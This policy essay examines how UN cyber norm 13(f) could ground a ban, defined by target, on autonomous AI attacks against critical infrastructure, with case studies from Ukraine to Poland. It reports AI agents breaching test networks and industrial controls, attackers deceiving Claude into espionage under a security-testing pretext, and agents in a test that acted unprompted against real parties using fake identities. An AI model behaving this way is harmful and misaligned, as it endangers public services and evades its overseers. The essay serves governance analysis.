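# Banning autonomous AI cyberattacks by target: building on the UN norm that protects critical infrastructure

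## The 2015 UN norm and the idea of a ban defined by target

In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts recommended, in norm 13(f), that states should not use cyber means to damage critical infrastructure or stop it from serving the public. Critical infrastructure means the facilities and systems that a society's vital services depend on, such as power grids, waterworks and hospitals. The norm is the closest states have come to a general agreement on which targets are off limits to cyberattack. AI systems can now carry out such attacks with little human help, and one idea for limiting them is to build on this norm with a stricter rule that bans AI systems from ever attacking certain targets, whatever else they are allowed to do on a network.

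### Autonomous cyber operations

A cyber operation uses code or network access to spy on, alter, disrupt or destroy someone else's systems. It is autonomous when an AI system chooses and carries out the steps without a person approving each one, though a person usually still sets the goal. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model drafts a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, uses it, looks at the result and decides what to do next. The agent can repeat this loop dozens of times with no human input. In older "AI-assisted" hacking, a model might write the phishing email, but a person ran the operation.

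Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a definition has to allow for that. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had tricked Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite an estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human guidance. A rule would cover that campaign if it applied to any operation in which a person did not approve each step, but not if it applied only to operations with no human involvement.

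AI capabilities have advanced a long way since then. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network it has built for testing attacks. They did so without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

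Zero Energy imitates a corporate network. A test by the American consultancy Booz Allen is closer to the subject of norm 13(f) because it used industrial control equipment, the kind that runs pumps and circuit breakers. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, they got from a breach at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes. The agents moved physical equipment, though in an isolated laboratory rather than a working plant.

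An agent can also attack a target that nobody chose for it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people and organisations without being told to. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to get it approved. The institute found no resulting harm and accepted that its own set-up had partly enabled the behaviour. A rule about targets that applies only to the person who picks the target would not cover those 10 runs.

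### Red lines, and lines drawn by target

A red line is an agreed prohibition that is meant to hold in all circumstances, without weighing each case. The ban on torture is a familiar example, because the UN convention against torture allows no exception for war or emergency. By contrast, most rules of war require weighing each case. For example, a commander may attack a military target if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain. A red line forbids even the rare act that would do more good than harm, which is a reason to keep red lines few and narrow.

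The term "red line" has become common in AI policy. Backers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines published the appeal in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The IPU, the world organisation of national parliaments, describes it as a demand for categorical prohibitions on what people may build or use AI to do. The IPU lists four dangers, including offensive cyber capabilities and the risk they pose to nuclear command and control.

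Most such proposals define their limits in terms of the AI system itself. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) refers to use cases, behaviours and capabilities, and the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) refers to harmful uses by humans and harmful autonomous behaviour by machines. OpenAI grades its own models partly by whether they can devise and carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. A ban defined by capability would take the same form, though OpenAI's standard is not itself a ban.

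A target-based red line defines the forbidden operation by what it is aimed at. Suppose an agent steals an administrator's password, spreads through a network and encrypts every disk it finds. Under a target-based rule, only the owner of the disks matters. The attack crosses the line if they belong to a hospital but not if they belong to a furniture shop, though attacking the shop may well be a crime under other law. A rule about tools would instead depend on which model or software carried out the attack. A rule about methods would depend on how the attack was done, and might forbid code that spreads by itself. A rule based on the amount of harm would require somebody to count the losses.

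Defining a ban by target is attractive because the target can, in principle, be known before an operation starts, whereas the harm often becomes clear only afterwards. Tools are a poor basis for a ban because defenders use the same ones to test their own networks. A target-based rule requires an agreed list of protected systems and some way for the attacker to recognise them. It adds no protection for systems that are not on the list.

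### How norm 13(f) came about

The United States promoted the norm first. Secretary of State John Kerry set it out as a principle for "time of peace" in a speech in Seoul in May 2015, reproduced in Lawfare's *Secretary Of State John Kerry On "An Open and Secure Internet"*. The same month, Christopher Painter, the State Department's cyber coordinator, presented four such norms to a Senate subcommittee. He called them voluntary measures of self-restraint (Painter 2015, *Testimony of Christopher M. E. Painter*) and said they were needed because states can use cyber tools well below the level at which the law on the use of force applies. He added that the United States had proposed several of them to the UN experts then in session.

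Those experts formed a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small body that the UN convenes to study a subject and report on it. Its members came from 20 states, including the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Pakistan. The group met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and adopted its report by consensus. Paragraph 13 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists eleven norms. The sixth, norm 13(f), is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of that infrastructure in serving the public.

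The negotiation added a clause about international legal obligations that Painter's American draft lacked, and the clause's effect is disputed. The United States had proposed its norms for peacetime, but the GGE's list has no such limit. The GGE's eleven norms also omit a fourth American norm, against stealing trade secrets to help one's own companies.

The wording also means that norm 13(f) is not purely target-based, because the attacker's intention and the effect on the service matter too. Norm 13(k), which covers the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, comes closer. Under it, states should not support activity to harm those teams' systems, and the text has no clause about other legal obligations.

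Contemporary observers disagreed about how much the GGE had achieved. Just Security's *"International Cyber Stability" and the UN Group of Governmental Experts* counted any agreement as a significant diplomatic victory for Washington, because the group included its main cyber adversaries. Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, doubted that the infrastructure norm clarified much, since states define critical infrastructure so differently and so broadly. He also expected each side to claim success, the Americans for their preferred norms and the Russians for a first step towards new international law. This difference matters to anyone drafting a ban, because it means that some governments accepted the norm as an end point while others saw it as a step towards new law.

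On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly, which represents the UN's full membership, adopted resolution 70/237, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015), without a vote. It welcomed the experts' report and called on all member states to be guided by it in their use of information technology. A later GGE restated the eleven norms and explained each one in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021).

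### What "voluntary, non-binding" means

The GGE called its norms "voluntary, non-binding", which distinguishes them from treaties and customary international law. A treaty binds the states that consent to it. A state that breaks a treaty is legally responsible, may owe reparation, and may face countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that the law allows an injured state to take in response. Customary international law arises when states generally follow a practice because they accept it as law. It then binds nearly all states, including those that never agreed to a text.

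A voluntary norm is not legally binding. According to the United Nations' 2015 report, norms "reflect the expectations of the international community" and allow others to judge what a state does and intends. A state that ignores one faces political consequences, such as accusations, loss of standing, and perhaps less goodwill at the next negotiation. Some attacks on infrastructure also break binding law, such as the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force, and the legal consequences then come from that law, not the norm. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), in which all UN members discussed cyber security from 2019 to 2025, confirmed that norms neither replace nor alter states' rights and obligations under international law, in a passage that the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces.

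Norm 13(f) is not yet a red line, because states may decline to follow it and the GGE wrote that its norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise permits. A drafter who wants the prohibition to hold in all circumstances has to add that to the norm.

The norm is also unlikely to become customary law on its own, because custom requires states to act from a sense of legal duty, and they have described this norm as voluntary each time they have reaffirmed it. The experts of 2021 allowed for further binding obligations "if appropriate", and states in the UN talks have been divided ever since over whether to create them. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, records that Russia and several partners tabled the outline of a binding convention, while the United States, Germany, Canada and others replied that the real problem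 is poor compliance with existing rules. States will now continue the argument in the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum that began work in 2026 and whose remit includes possible additional norms. A draft ban on AI attacks against infrastructure would face the same division there.

### The companion norms, 13(g) and 13(h)

Two neighbouring norms concern states whose infrastructure may be attacked. Under one of them, norm 13(g), states should take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure. In the UN's 2021 report, the experts added that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, and that designating a system as critical can itself help to protect it.

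Under norm 13(h), a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose infrastructure is under cyberattack, and to requests to curb attacks that come from its own territory. The 2021 experts asked only for whatever help is available and practicable, and did not expect the helper to guarantee a result. Grigsby still thought this norm was the more significant advance, because requests between national response teams often went unanswered for days, and some contact points in an existing network against cybercrime did not answer the phone at all.

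Autonomous operations make that arrangement less effective. If an agent can cross from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in 15 minutes, as one did in the Booz Allen laboratory, help that arrives after several days can assist with repairs but not with defence. Critical infrastructure then depends more on the attacker's restraint under 13(f) and on the protection already in place under 13(g).

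### Why start from this norm

Norm 13(f)'s first advantage for people who want limits on AI is that governments have already accepted it. Kastelic found no state on record as explicitly opposing the eleven norms, although Cuba and Iran have complained that too few countries took part in writing them. Someone drafting a ban can therefore ask governments to apply an existing commitment, which is easier than asking them to make a new one.

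The norm also does not depend on the tool. It covers "ICT activity", the UN's term for anything done with information and communications technology, whether a person, a script or an AI agent does it. Rules based on capability go out of date faster. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models can complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Any threshold that names a level of skill will need rewriting at roughly that pace, while a rule that protects hospitals can stay the same as models improve.

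The norm does address states alone, however, so a criminal group or an AI company falls under it only through a government that knowingly supports the activity. That gap is one of several that a drafter has to deal with, and the questions come in roughly this order:

1. What does the existing wording forbid, and do states read it the same way?
2. Have states held back since 2015 when they had another country's infrastructure within reach?
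3. What have others already proposed for AI operations, and do they change the norm's substance or only the list of those it addresses?
4. Which targets belong on the list, given that each state now decides for itself what is critical?
5. What happens when one network serves a hospital and an army base at the same time?
6. Can an AI agent tell, from inside a network, what kind of system it has reached?
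7. Who would establish that an attack crossed the line, and on what evidence?
8. Does the finished clause give the right answer when someone tries it on attacks that have already happened?

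## What the norm forbids and how states have read it

Under norm 13(f), a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" cyber activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and that either "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of that infrastructure "to provide services to the public". Each of these phrases can be read narrowly or broadly, and governments have mostly not said which reading they accept. *Cyber red flags*, a paper from the think tank interface, cites the norm as an example of norms that can be "prohibitively ambiguous" technically and operationally.

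### The clause about international law

The norm's scope depends above all on the words "contrary to its obligations under international law". Weaver (2020), who sat in the GGE that explained the norm in 2021, gave the narrow reading in *Submission of Australia's independent expert*, writing that the activity must be attributable to a state and must violate one of that state's obligations under treaty or customary law. On this reading, the norm requires both harm to infrastructure and a breach of law, so it doesn't cover an operation that blacks out a city without breaking any rule of international law.

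On the broad reading, the clause only describes such attacks, because harming infrastructure that the public depends on is already unlawful. Campaigners often write as if this were settled. The CyberPeace Institute, which documents attacks on hospitals and aid organisations, describes a UN framework that "prohibits attacking sectors providing vital services to the public". The Geneva foundation ICT4Peace likewise refers to a norm "prohibiting cyber operations directed at critical infrastructure" in *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019). Both organisations quote the legal clause elsewhere on the same page, but neither argues that it makes no difference. The drafting history favours Weaver, since the negotiators would have had little reason to add the clause to the American draft if it changed nothing.

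Under the narrow reading, how much the norm forbids depends on which obligations a state accepts. The CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Estonia, publishes worked legal exercises. One of them, *Scenario 20*, examines whether a peacetime cyberattack on another country's public hospitals violates that country's sovereignty, unlawfully intervenes in its internal affairs or amounts to a use of force. Governments disagree about the sovereignty question. In a 2018 speech, Jeremy Wright, then the British Attorney General, denied that international law contains a separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means.

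Suppose a state switches off a foreign city's electricity for six hours to test a tool, making no demand and breaking no equipment. A government that treats sovereignty as a binding rule has good grounds to call this a breach of that rule, and norm 13(f) then applies. A government that shares Wright's view has to show either force or unlawful intervention, which requires coercion. It may find neither here, in which case the norm would not apply. When the UN talks ended in 2025, states still disagreed about how the rules on sovereignty, intervention and force apply in practice (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026, *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*).

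### Support, intention and effect

The words "knowingly support" extend the norm to proxies, so states cannot evade it by getting others to do the work, as Weaver put it. But Weaver's reading of the legal clause narrows this coverage, because private hackers' acts are usually attributable to a state only if the hackers worked under its direction or control. For example, a government that gives a criminal gang the passwords to a water utility and leaves the rest to the gang has supported an attack without directing it.

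The broad reading treats the support itself as the breach. There is good precedent for this in a 1986 case, in which the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken its own obligations by arming and training the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it did not attribute the rebels' conduct in general to the United States. A different norm, 13(c), covers states that merely tolerate a gang. Under that norm, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts.

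Neither the 2021 UN experts' report nor the British and Australian papers on the norms define "intentionally". The word could require that the attacker meant to harm critical infrastructure, or only that the attacker foresaw the harm and went ahead. The choice of reading decides whether the norm covers self-spreading code that someone releases against a bank and that then reaches a hospital. It also matters for autonomous operations, since an agent may reach a hospital that its operator never had in mind.

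The position of "intentionally" also causes a problem. It comes before "damages" but not before "otherwise impairs", so a strict reader could require intention for damage but not for impairment. That would be odd, because the milder harm would then be easier to count as a breach. The meaning also shifts easily in paraphrase. Within two pages, ICT4Peace describes the norm both as covering operations that "deliberately damage" infrastructure and as prohibiting "cyber interference" with it.

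"Damages" might mean only physical destruction, or it might also include wiped data and lost function. Lawyers also disagree about whether a cyberattack can count as an "armed attack", the threshold for self-defence. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, on an operation against a power grid, the absence of destructive effects weighs strongly against classifying the operation as an armed attack. But the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that some of its experts would count an operation with severe effects on critical infrastructure, even if it destroyed nothing.

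Norm 13(f) partly avoids that dispute because it also covers activity that "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of critical infrastructure. On the broad reading, this includes anything that stops or degrades a service, such as ransomware that locks a hospital's records or a flood of traffic that takes an emergency line offline. The narrow reading takes "otherwise" to imply harm about as serious as damage. The commentary in the 2021 United Nations report gives some support to both readings. In explaining why the norm matters, the experts described infrastructure that an attack had "significantly impaired or damaged", which fits the narrow reading, but they also asked states to control any operation of theirs that "may impact" infrastructure abroad, which fits the broad one.

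Practical guides tend to omit this half of the norm. Kerttunen and Tikk's guide for governments, *Putting Cyber Norms in Practice* (2021), titles its chapter on 13(f) "Do not damage critical infrastructure", and the CyberPeace Institute uses the same heading. A drafter who starts from such a summary could leave out attacks that cause no damage.

The last phrase, "to provide services to the public", ties impairment to a function. Stealing payroll files from an electricity company, for example, does not impair its service. Read narrowly, the phrase also excludes systems that provide no services to the public, such as nuclear command systems, the networks through which a state controls and communicates with its nuclear forces. On the broad reading, the phrase qualifies only impairment, so damage to anything a state has designated as critical counts. The experts of 2021 gave this reading some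 support by calling critical infrastructure a "national asset" and mentioning national security among the things that suffer when it fails. Still, a list meant to protect nuclear command systems should name them rather than rely on the wording of 13(f).

### The commentary of 2021

Paragraphs 42 to 46 of the United Nations report come closest to a shared reading of the norm. Experts from 25 states agreed on them by consensus, including experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council and from India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Kenya and South Africa. They justified the norm on the grounds that attacks on critical infrastructure can cascade across borders, endanger the population and escalate into conflict.

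Under paragraph 44, each state determines which of its infrastructure is critical. Paragraph 45 gives examples, including health care, energy and electoral processes, as well as infrastructure that serves several countries, such as the technical core of the internet. A year earlier, Weaver had described how some states were reluctant to single out any sector, in case leaving others out looked like permission to attack them. The experts addressed this worry by stating that their examples do not stop a state from designating other infrastructure, and that omitting a category does not condone attacks on it.

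A target-based red line can use that disclaimer but not the method of paragraph 44. If each state decides what is critical, the potential victim controls the scope of the rule and can change it at any time, possibly without telling anyone. That does little harm in a voluntary norm, but under an absolute prohibition an attacker could cross the line without any way of knowing where it was, and a state could put any system it liked off limits. The CyberPeace Institute wants governments to be more open about what they designate and points to the lists that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States provide. It expects such lists to lead to a common understanding over time.

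Paragraph 46 addresses states that might carry out attacks. The experts encouraged every government to adopt policies and laws for cyber operations, whether its own or those of groups it supports, that may affect another country's infrastructure or essential services. Such operations should be consistent with the norm, comply with international law and undergo "comprehensive review and oversight". Here too the experts were close to Weaver, who had recommended that states with offensive capabilities speak publicly about how they authorise their use and commit themselves to a similar review. This may be the most useful of the five paragraphs for someone drafting limits on AI operations, because in it the experts already call for a check inside the attacking government.

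### Whether the norm adds anything to existing law

In March 2021, two months before the experts finished, all UN members accepted the limit that the 2015 GGE had placed on its norms. Paragraph 25 of the first OEWG's report confirms that the norms are not meant to prohibit anything the law otherwise allows, and paragraph 31 repeats norm 13(f) with its legal clause intact. Both the clause and paragraph 25 therefore exempt lawful operations from the norm. If a drafter deleted only the clause, paragraph 25 would still exempt them.

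A serious objection to norm 13(f) is that it seems to add nothing. It is voluntary and covers only acts that international law already forbids, and that law is binding and gives the injured state remedies. The norm might even do harm, if governments find it convenient to accuse each other of breaking a norm when they could have alleged a breach of law. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also judges that the 2015 norms and the agreement that international law applies in cyberspace have had "a negligible impact".

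ICT4Peace draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that political promises of restraint matter all the more because it is uncertain how international law applies to cyber operations. But the legal clause in norm 13(f) brings the same uncertainty into the norm. A government that doubts whether a six-hour blackout is unlawful must also doubt whether it breaches 13(f). The argument works only for a promise to leave infrastructure alone whether or not the law forbids attacking it, so it supports a new commitment better than it defends 13(f). ICT4Peace in effect asked for such a promise when it called on governments, especially those with offensive capabilities, to confirm publicly that they would respect the prohibition.

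The wording of the experts' report supports a more modest reply. In paragraph 46 the experts listed consistency with the norm and compliance with international law as separate requirements, and in paragraph 18 they called on states to refrain from uses of technology "not in line with" the norms. Neither passage makes much sense if the norm only repeats the law. Existing law also does not plainly require every state to conduct the internal review that the experts recommended. The norm therefore has some content of its own, but that content is procedural and does not prohibit any additional attacks.

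The norm may also help after an attack. Much of the relevant law does not mention power stations or waterworks, but 13(f) specifically covers critical infrastructure and gives governments agreed words for condemning an attack on it. The CyberPeace Institute recommends that states name the law or norm violated whenever they publicly blame another state. On Weaver's reading, however, a state that accuses another of violating 13(f) is also alleging a breach of law and should be ready to say which law.

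The objection is right about the prohibition but goes too far about the norm as a whole. On the narrow reading, which is better supported, 13(f) prohibits almost nothing that existing law doesn't already prohibit. A red line would have to forbid at least some operations that are lawful now, or that some governments consider lawful.

### What governments have said

National statements on the norm are short and cautious. The United Kingdom's *Non-Paper on Efforts to Implement Norms of Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2019) has only two sentences on 13(f). In them, the British government recognised that states have a "legitimate right to develop sovereign cyber capabilities", provided they use them in accordance with international law, and referred readers to Wright's speech. It did not name any targets it would refrain from attacking. On 13(g), which concerns protecting a state's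 own infrastructure, it wrote several paragraphs about regulation, mapping critical systems and training.

Norm 13(k), on emergency response teams, does not mention legal obligations, but the United Kingdom added this limit in its paper, agreeing only that a state should not act against such teams in ways "contrary to its legal obligations". This matters to a drafter because a government that wants to preserve its freedom to act may read an exception into a text that has none. The paper also describes its contents as best practice, not as evidence of state practice for the purposes of customary law, which makes it harder to argue later that the norm has become a binding rule.

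Australia's 2020 submission expresses Weaver's own views as an expert. It reads the legal clause as strictly as the British paper does, but also asks governments to publicly reaffirm that they will follow the norm and refrain from conduct that violates it.

The best record of the other powers' positions is Kastelic's chapter in the volume by Dominioni and Persi Paoli, which covers more than 800 interventions on norms between 2021 and 2025. The United States called for better compliance and joined Australia in supporting a fuller commentary on the three infrastructure norms. China described how it had put these norms into its domestic law. It also proposed additions, including that technology suppliers should not install backdoors in their products, and saw no conflict between carrying out old norms and writing new ones.

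Russia objects to the norms being voluntary. In the first session, its delegates argued that voluntary norms benefit the states with the strongest cyber capabilities. In a statement on the website of Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, they called the emphasis on implementing only the existing list a "distortion of the mandate" of the working group. They also rejected reporting requirements until states take on legal obligations. Russia (2024) wanted universal, binding rules, and its list of suggested new norms begins with each state's sovereign right to secure and govern its own information space. Russia would probably make that proposal again if states reopened the 2015 text to strengthen the protection of power grids.

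Governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America took up other parts of the subject:

- India stressed the critical nature of the technical infrastructure that keeps the internet running.
- Singapore named ransomware as a leading threat to critical infrastructure, and drew attention to electoral systems and civil aviation.
- Mauritius, like Fiji, was concerned with capacity, and suggested that developing countries would benefit from help in working out which of their infrastructure is critical.
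- Cuba, besides its complaint about how few states wrote the norms, doubted that voluntary norms could be effective.

Southeast Asian ministers also acted as a group, subscribing in principle to all eleven norms in 2018. ASEAN, their regional association, has since published a checklist of steps for carrying out the norms. States need not take every step and may follow their own priorities.

Most of these statements concern how a state protects its own infrastructure, which sectors deserve attention, or whether the norms should become law. Very few governments said what their own cyber forces would not do, although that is the subject of 13(f). Their general support for the norm is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a ban on particular targets.

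### Whether the norm applies in war

Although the GGE left the American peacetime limit out of its list, the United States and its allies kept it in later joint statements. But in the UN talks, states did not argue as if the limit applied. Kastelic lists governments, including those of the United States, Ukraine, Germany, China and Russia, that cited cyber incidents during armed conflicts as examples of states failing to observe the norms. That is hard to reconcile with a peacetime-only reading, though these governments may have meant the norms in general and not 13(f) in particular.

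The dispute over whether the norm applies in wartime matters less than it seems to, because 13(f) forbids only attacks that breach a state's obligations under international law. In an armed conflict, those obligations include the law of armed conflict, which sometimes permits an attack on a power station that supplies an army. Even if 13(f) applies in wartime, it would not forbid an attack that this law permits.

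A draft red line has to state that it applies during armed conflict and that it forbids attacks on the listed targets even where the law of armed conflict would allow them. Otherwise, governments that regard the norms as peacetime rules can treat the ban as suspended when fighting begins.

### Pre-positioning

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system to be able to disrupt it later. It is already a concern, and the Carnegie Endowment quotes a warning about infrastructure "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States". Pre-positioning raises the question of whether an intruder who has entered a grid operator's network, but has so far changed nothing important, has breached norm 13(f).

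The norm's wording probably does not forbid dormant access, because it refers to activity that "damages" or "impairs", and dormant access does neither. The legal clause is a second obstacle. Dormant access looks much like espionage, and most international lawyers hold that peacetime espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be.

There are three arguments on the other side. First, paragraph 46 of the experts' commentary covers operations that "may impact" infrastructure, which fits an implant placed for later use, but the paragraph recommends a review and does not widen the norm. Second, the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use. Secret access threatens nobody while it stays secret, so this argument would help only if the intruder revealed the access and attached a demand. Third, the intrusion arguably impairs the service if the operator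 has to shut equipment down to remove it, but the intruder hoped that nobody would notice, which makes it hard to call the impairment intentional.

Norm 13(i) is a better basis, though people seldom mention it in this context. Under it, states should seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". In the United Nations report, the experts suggested that states prohibit the introduction of such functions, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that may compromise networks, "including in critical infrastructure". They were discussing the supply chain and national measures, so the passage does not commit states to stay out of other countries' grids. But it does show that states can agree on language about hidden access that has not yet caused damage.

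A ban on autonomous operations therefore has to mention access expressly if it is to cover pre-positioning. This matters more with AI agents, because an agent already inside a control network may need only minutes to go from access to damage. Banning access is politically difficult because the same foothold can serve an intelligence service that wants to read files or a military unit that wants to open circuit breakers, and often nothing in the code shows which of them put it there. A clause against all unauthorised access to listed targets would be clear, but it would also ban spying on them, which many governments will refuse to give up. Governments would more readily accept a clause against access "for the purpose of" disruption, but violations would be much harder to prove.

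### The 2025 report and the Global Mechanism

The second OEWG adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 and left norm 13(f) unchanged. Paragraph 33 of the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) repeats the sentence exempting lawful operations from the norms. States also reaffirmed that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical.

Paragraph 34(b) is slightly broader. In it, states described the danger of activity that intentionally damages or otherwise impairs critical infrastructure, without adding the words about international law. An advocate of the broad reading could cite this as a sign that states now object to the harm itself. This support is thin because the 2021 experts had used almost the same words in paragraph 42 of their report, the sentence describes a risk rather than setting a standard of conduct, and paragraph 33 comes just before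 it.

The states noted that AI models had "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious cyber activity. Several delegations proposed new norms, some about AI, but none won consensus. The states also did not finish a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the existing norms. Russia, Egypt and the United States had reservations about the checklist, and Cuba and Iran opposed it.

All of this passed to the Global Mechanism in 2026. Under the agreed arrangements, states discuss norms in its plenary sessions and can raise them in its thematic groups. The OEWG often mixed its talks on voluntary norms with those on binding rules, and Kastelic suggests that the new forum separate them. Governments' statements when they adopted the 2025 report suggest that few had changed their positions. A group that includes Russia, China, Iran and Cuba wants the Mechanism to create a new legal regime, while others,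 such as Israel and Malta, expect it to concentrate on existing norms.

A proposal on autonomous attacks could enter this forum as further commentary on 13(f), as a twelfth norm or as part of a treaty. Commentary is the easiest to agree on, since the United States and Australia have already supported more of it for the infrastructure norms. But 13(f) goes no further than existing law, so commentary on it could not create a red line by itself. A twelfth norm would conflict with paragraph 33 unless states expressly made an exception. A treaty could bind the states that joined it, but the governments that most want one also want it to settle much larger questions about who controls information.

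## What states have done since 2015 when infrastructure was attacked

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the new norms, hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine. Governments have since accused one another of several more operations against infrastructure. What the accusers cite and how the accused reply show how much weight states give norm 13(f). A denial suggests that the accused state accepts the rule, or at least does not want to be seen breaking it, while an open defence suggests that it reads the rule differently.

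### Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016

In the 2015 attack, the hackers took remote control of systems at three regional electricity companies and opened their circuit breakers. *Protecting Critical Infrastructure in Cyber Warfare* (Wallace and Reeves, 2020) puts the number of customers affected at 225,000. The outages lasted between one and six hours. On 17 December 2016, a second attack hit a substation north of Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power supply for roughly an hour. The malware used in that attack, Industroyer, could send commands to the breakers itself.

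Ukraine soon blamed Russia's security services for the first blackout, but its partners took years to do the same. In February 2016, American investigators confirmed that hackers had caused the blackout, but did not name anyone. In February 2020, the United Kingdom blamed both blackouts on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. That October, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of operations, including the two that caused the blackouts. The charges were conspiracy, computer hacking and fraud under American law, and did not depend on the UN norm. Russia denied involvement.

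Wallace and Reeves stress that the 2015 attack took place during an armed conflict. A government that regarded the norm as a peacetime rule therefore had a reason not to cite it.

### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, attackers hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code, NotPetya, looked like ransomware but scrambled data beyond recovery and spread by itself. It disabled Ukrainian banks, ministries and the computers that monitored radiation at Chernobyl, then reached companies abroad, including the shipping line Maersk and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

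In February 2018, the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, rejected the accusation as groundless. Britain accused Russia of disregarding Ukrainian sovereignty, three months before Jeremy Wright denied that cyber operations could breach a separate rule on sovereignty. The White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate. Neither government cited norm 13(f). In April, EU ministers condemned the attack and repeated the 2015 UN report's position that states should not support cyber activity contrary to international law. That is how 13(f) begins, but the ministers left out the part about critical infrastructure.

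### Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023

Volt Typhoon is the American name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that kept hidden access to infrastructure in the United States. Microsoft and several governments disclosed its activity in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies reported that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and stayed in some for at least five years. The agencies did not publish the number of victims. Because the group's targets made little sense for ordinary espionage, they judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment.

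The intrusions caused no blackout or other known loss of service, and 13(f) probably does not cover dormant access. The agencies' report was a technical warning that cited neither the norm nor international law. China publicly denied the allegations, and its national computer virus centre suggested that American agencies had invented the story. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva had privately linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as a tacit admission.

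The United States has faced a similar allegation. In June 2019, The New York Times reported that American forces had placed code inside Russia's electricity grid, and President Trump called the report untrue. Both governments have publicly denied having this kind of access, although they could argue that the norm's wording allows it.

### Albania, 2022

The most precise use of the norm followed a smaller attack, which took down the Albanian government's online services in July 2022. Citizens relied on these services for much of their dealings with the state. Albania blamed Iran, which rejected the charge, and broke off diplomatic relations that September.

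The White House then accused Iran of disregarding a norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. It did not cite norm 13(f) by number, but it repeated much of the text. It added that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical infrastructure, and the UN experts let each state decide which of its infrastructure is critical. The White House described the norm as one of peacetime behaviour and left out the clause about obligations under international law.

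The EU used similar terms in its declaration *Cyber-attacks*, stating that the attack had targeted critical infrastructure, affected "the delivery of public services" and gone against norms that all UN members had endorsed. Both statements use the broad reading of 13(f).

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, concluded in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the attacks were purely destructive.

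At the wind and solar farms, the intruders used default passwords to reach the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator, then corrupted their software or deleted their files. The operators lost contact with the sites, but the sites kept generating electricity. Even if all 30 sites had stopped, the national grid would have stayed stable. At the large heating plant, security software blocked the program meant to wipe the computers.

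Poland did not disclose an attack on a second heating plant until August 2026. The intruders had shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a plant serving 50,000 residents, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Staff reacted quickly, and the plant kept supplying heat.

The investigators found that the sabotage at the substations was at least partly automated, working through the devices in order of network address. They also found that a language model had probably written most of one of the wiping scripts, which contained nothing distinctive that could help identify its author.

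Someone had also been exploring the large plant's network, especially its industrial controls, since March. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this was the same intruder. If it was, the intruder moved from hidden access to attempted sabotage within nine months.

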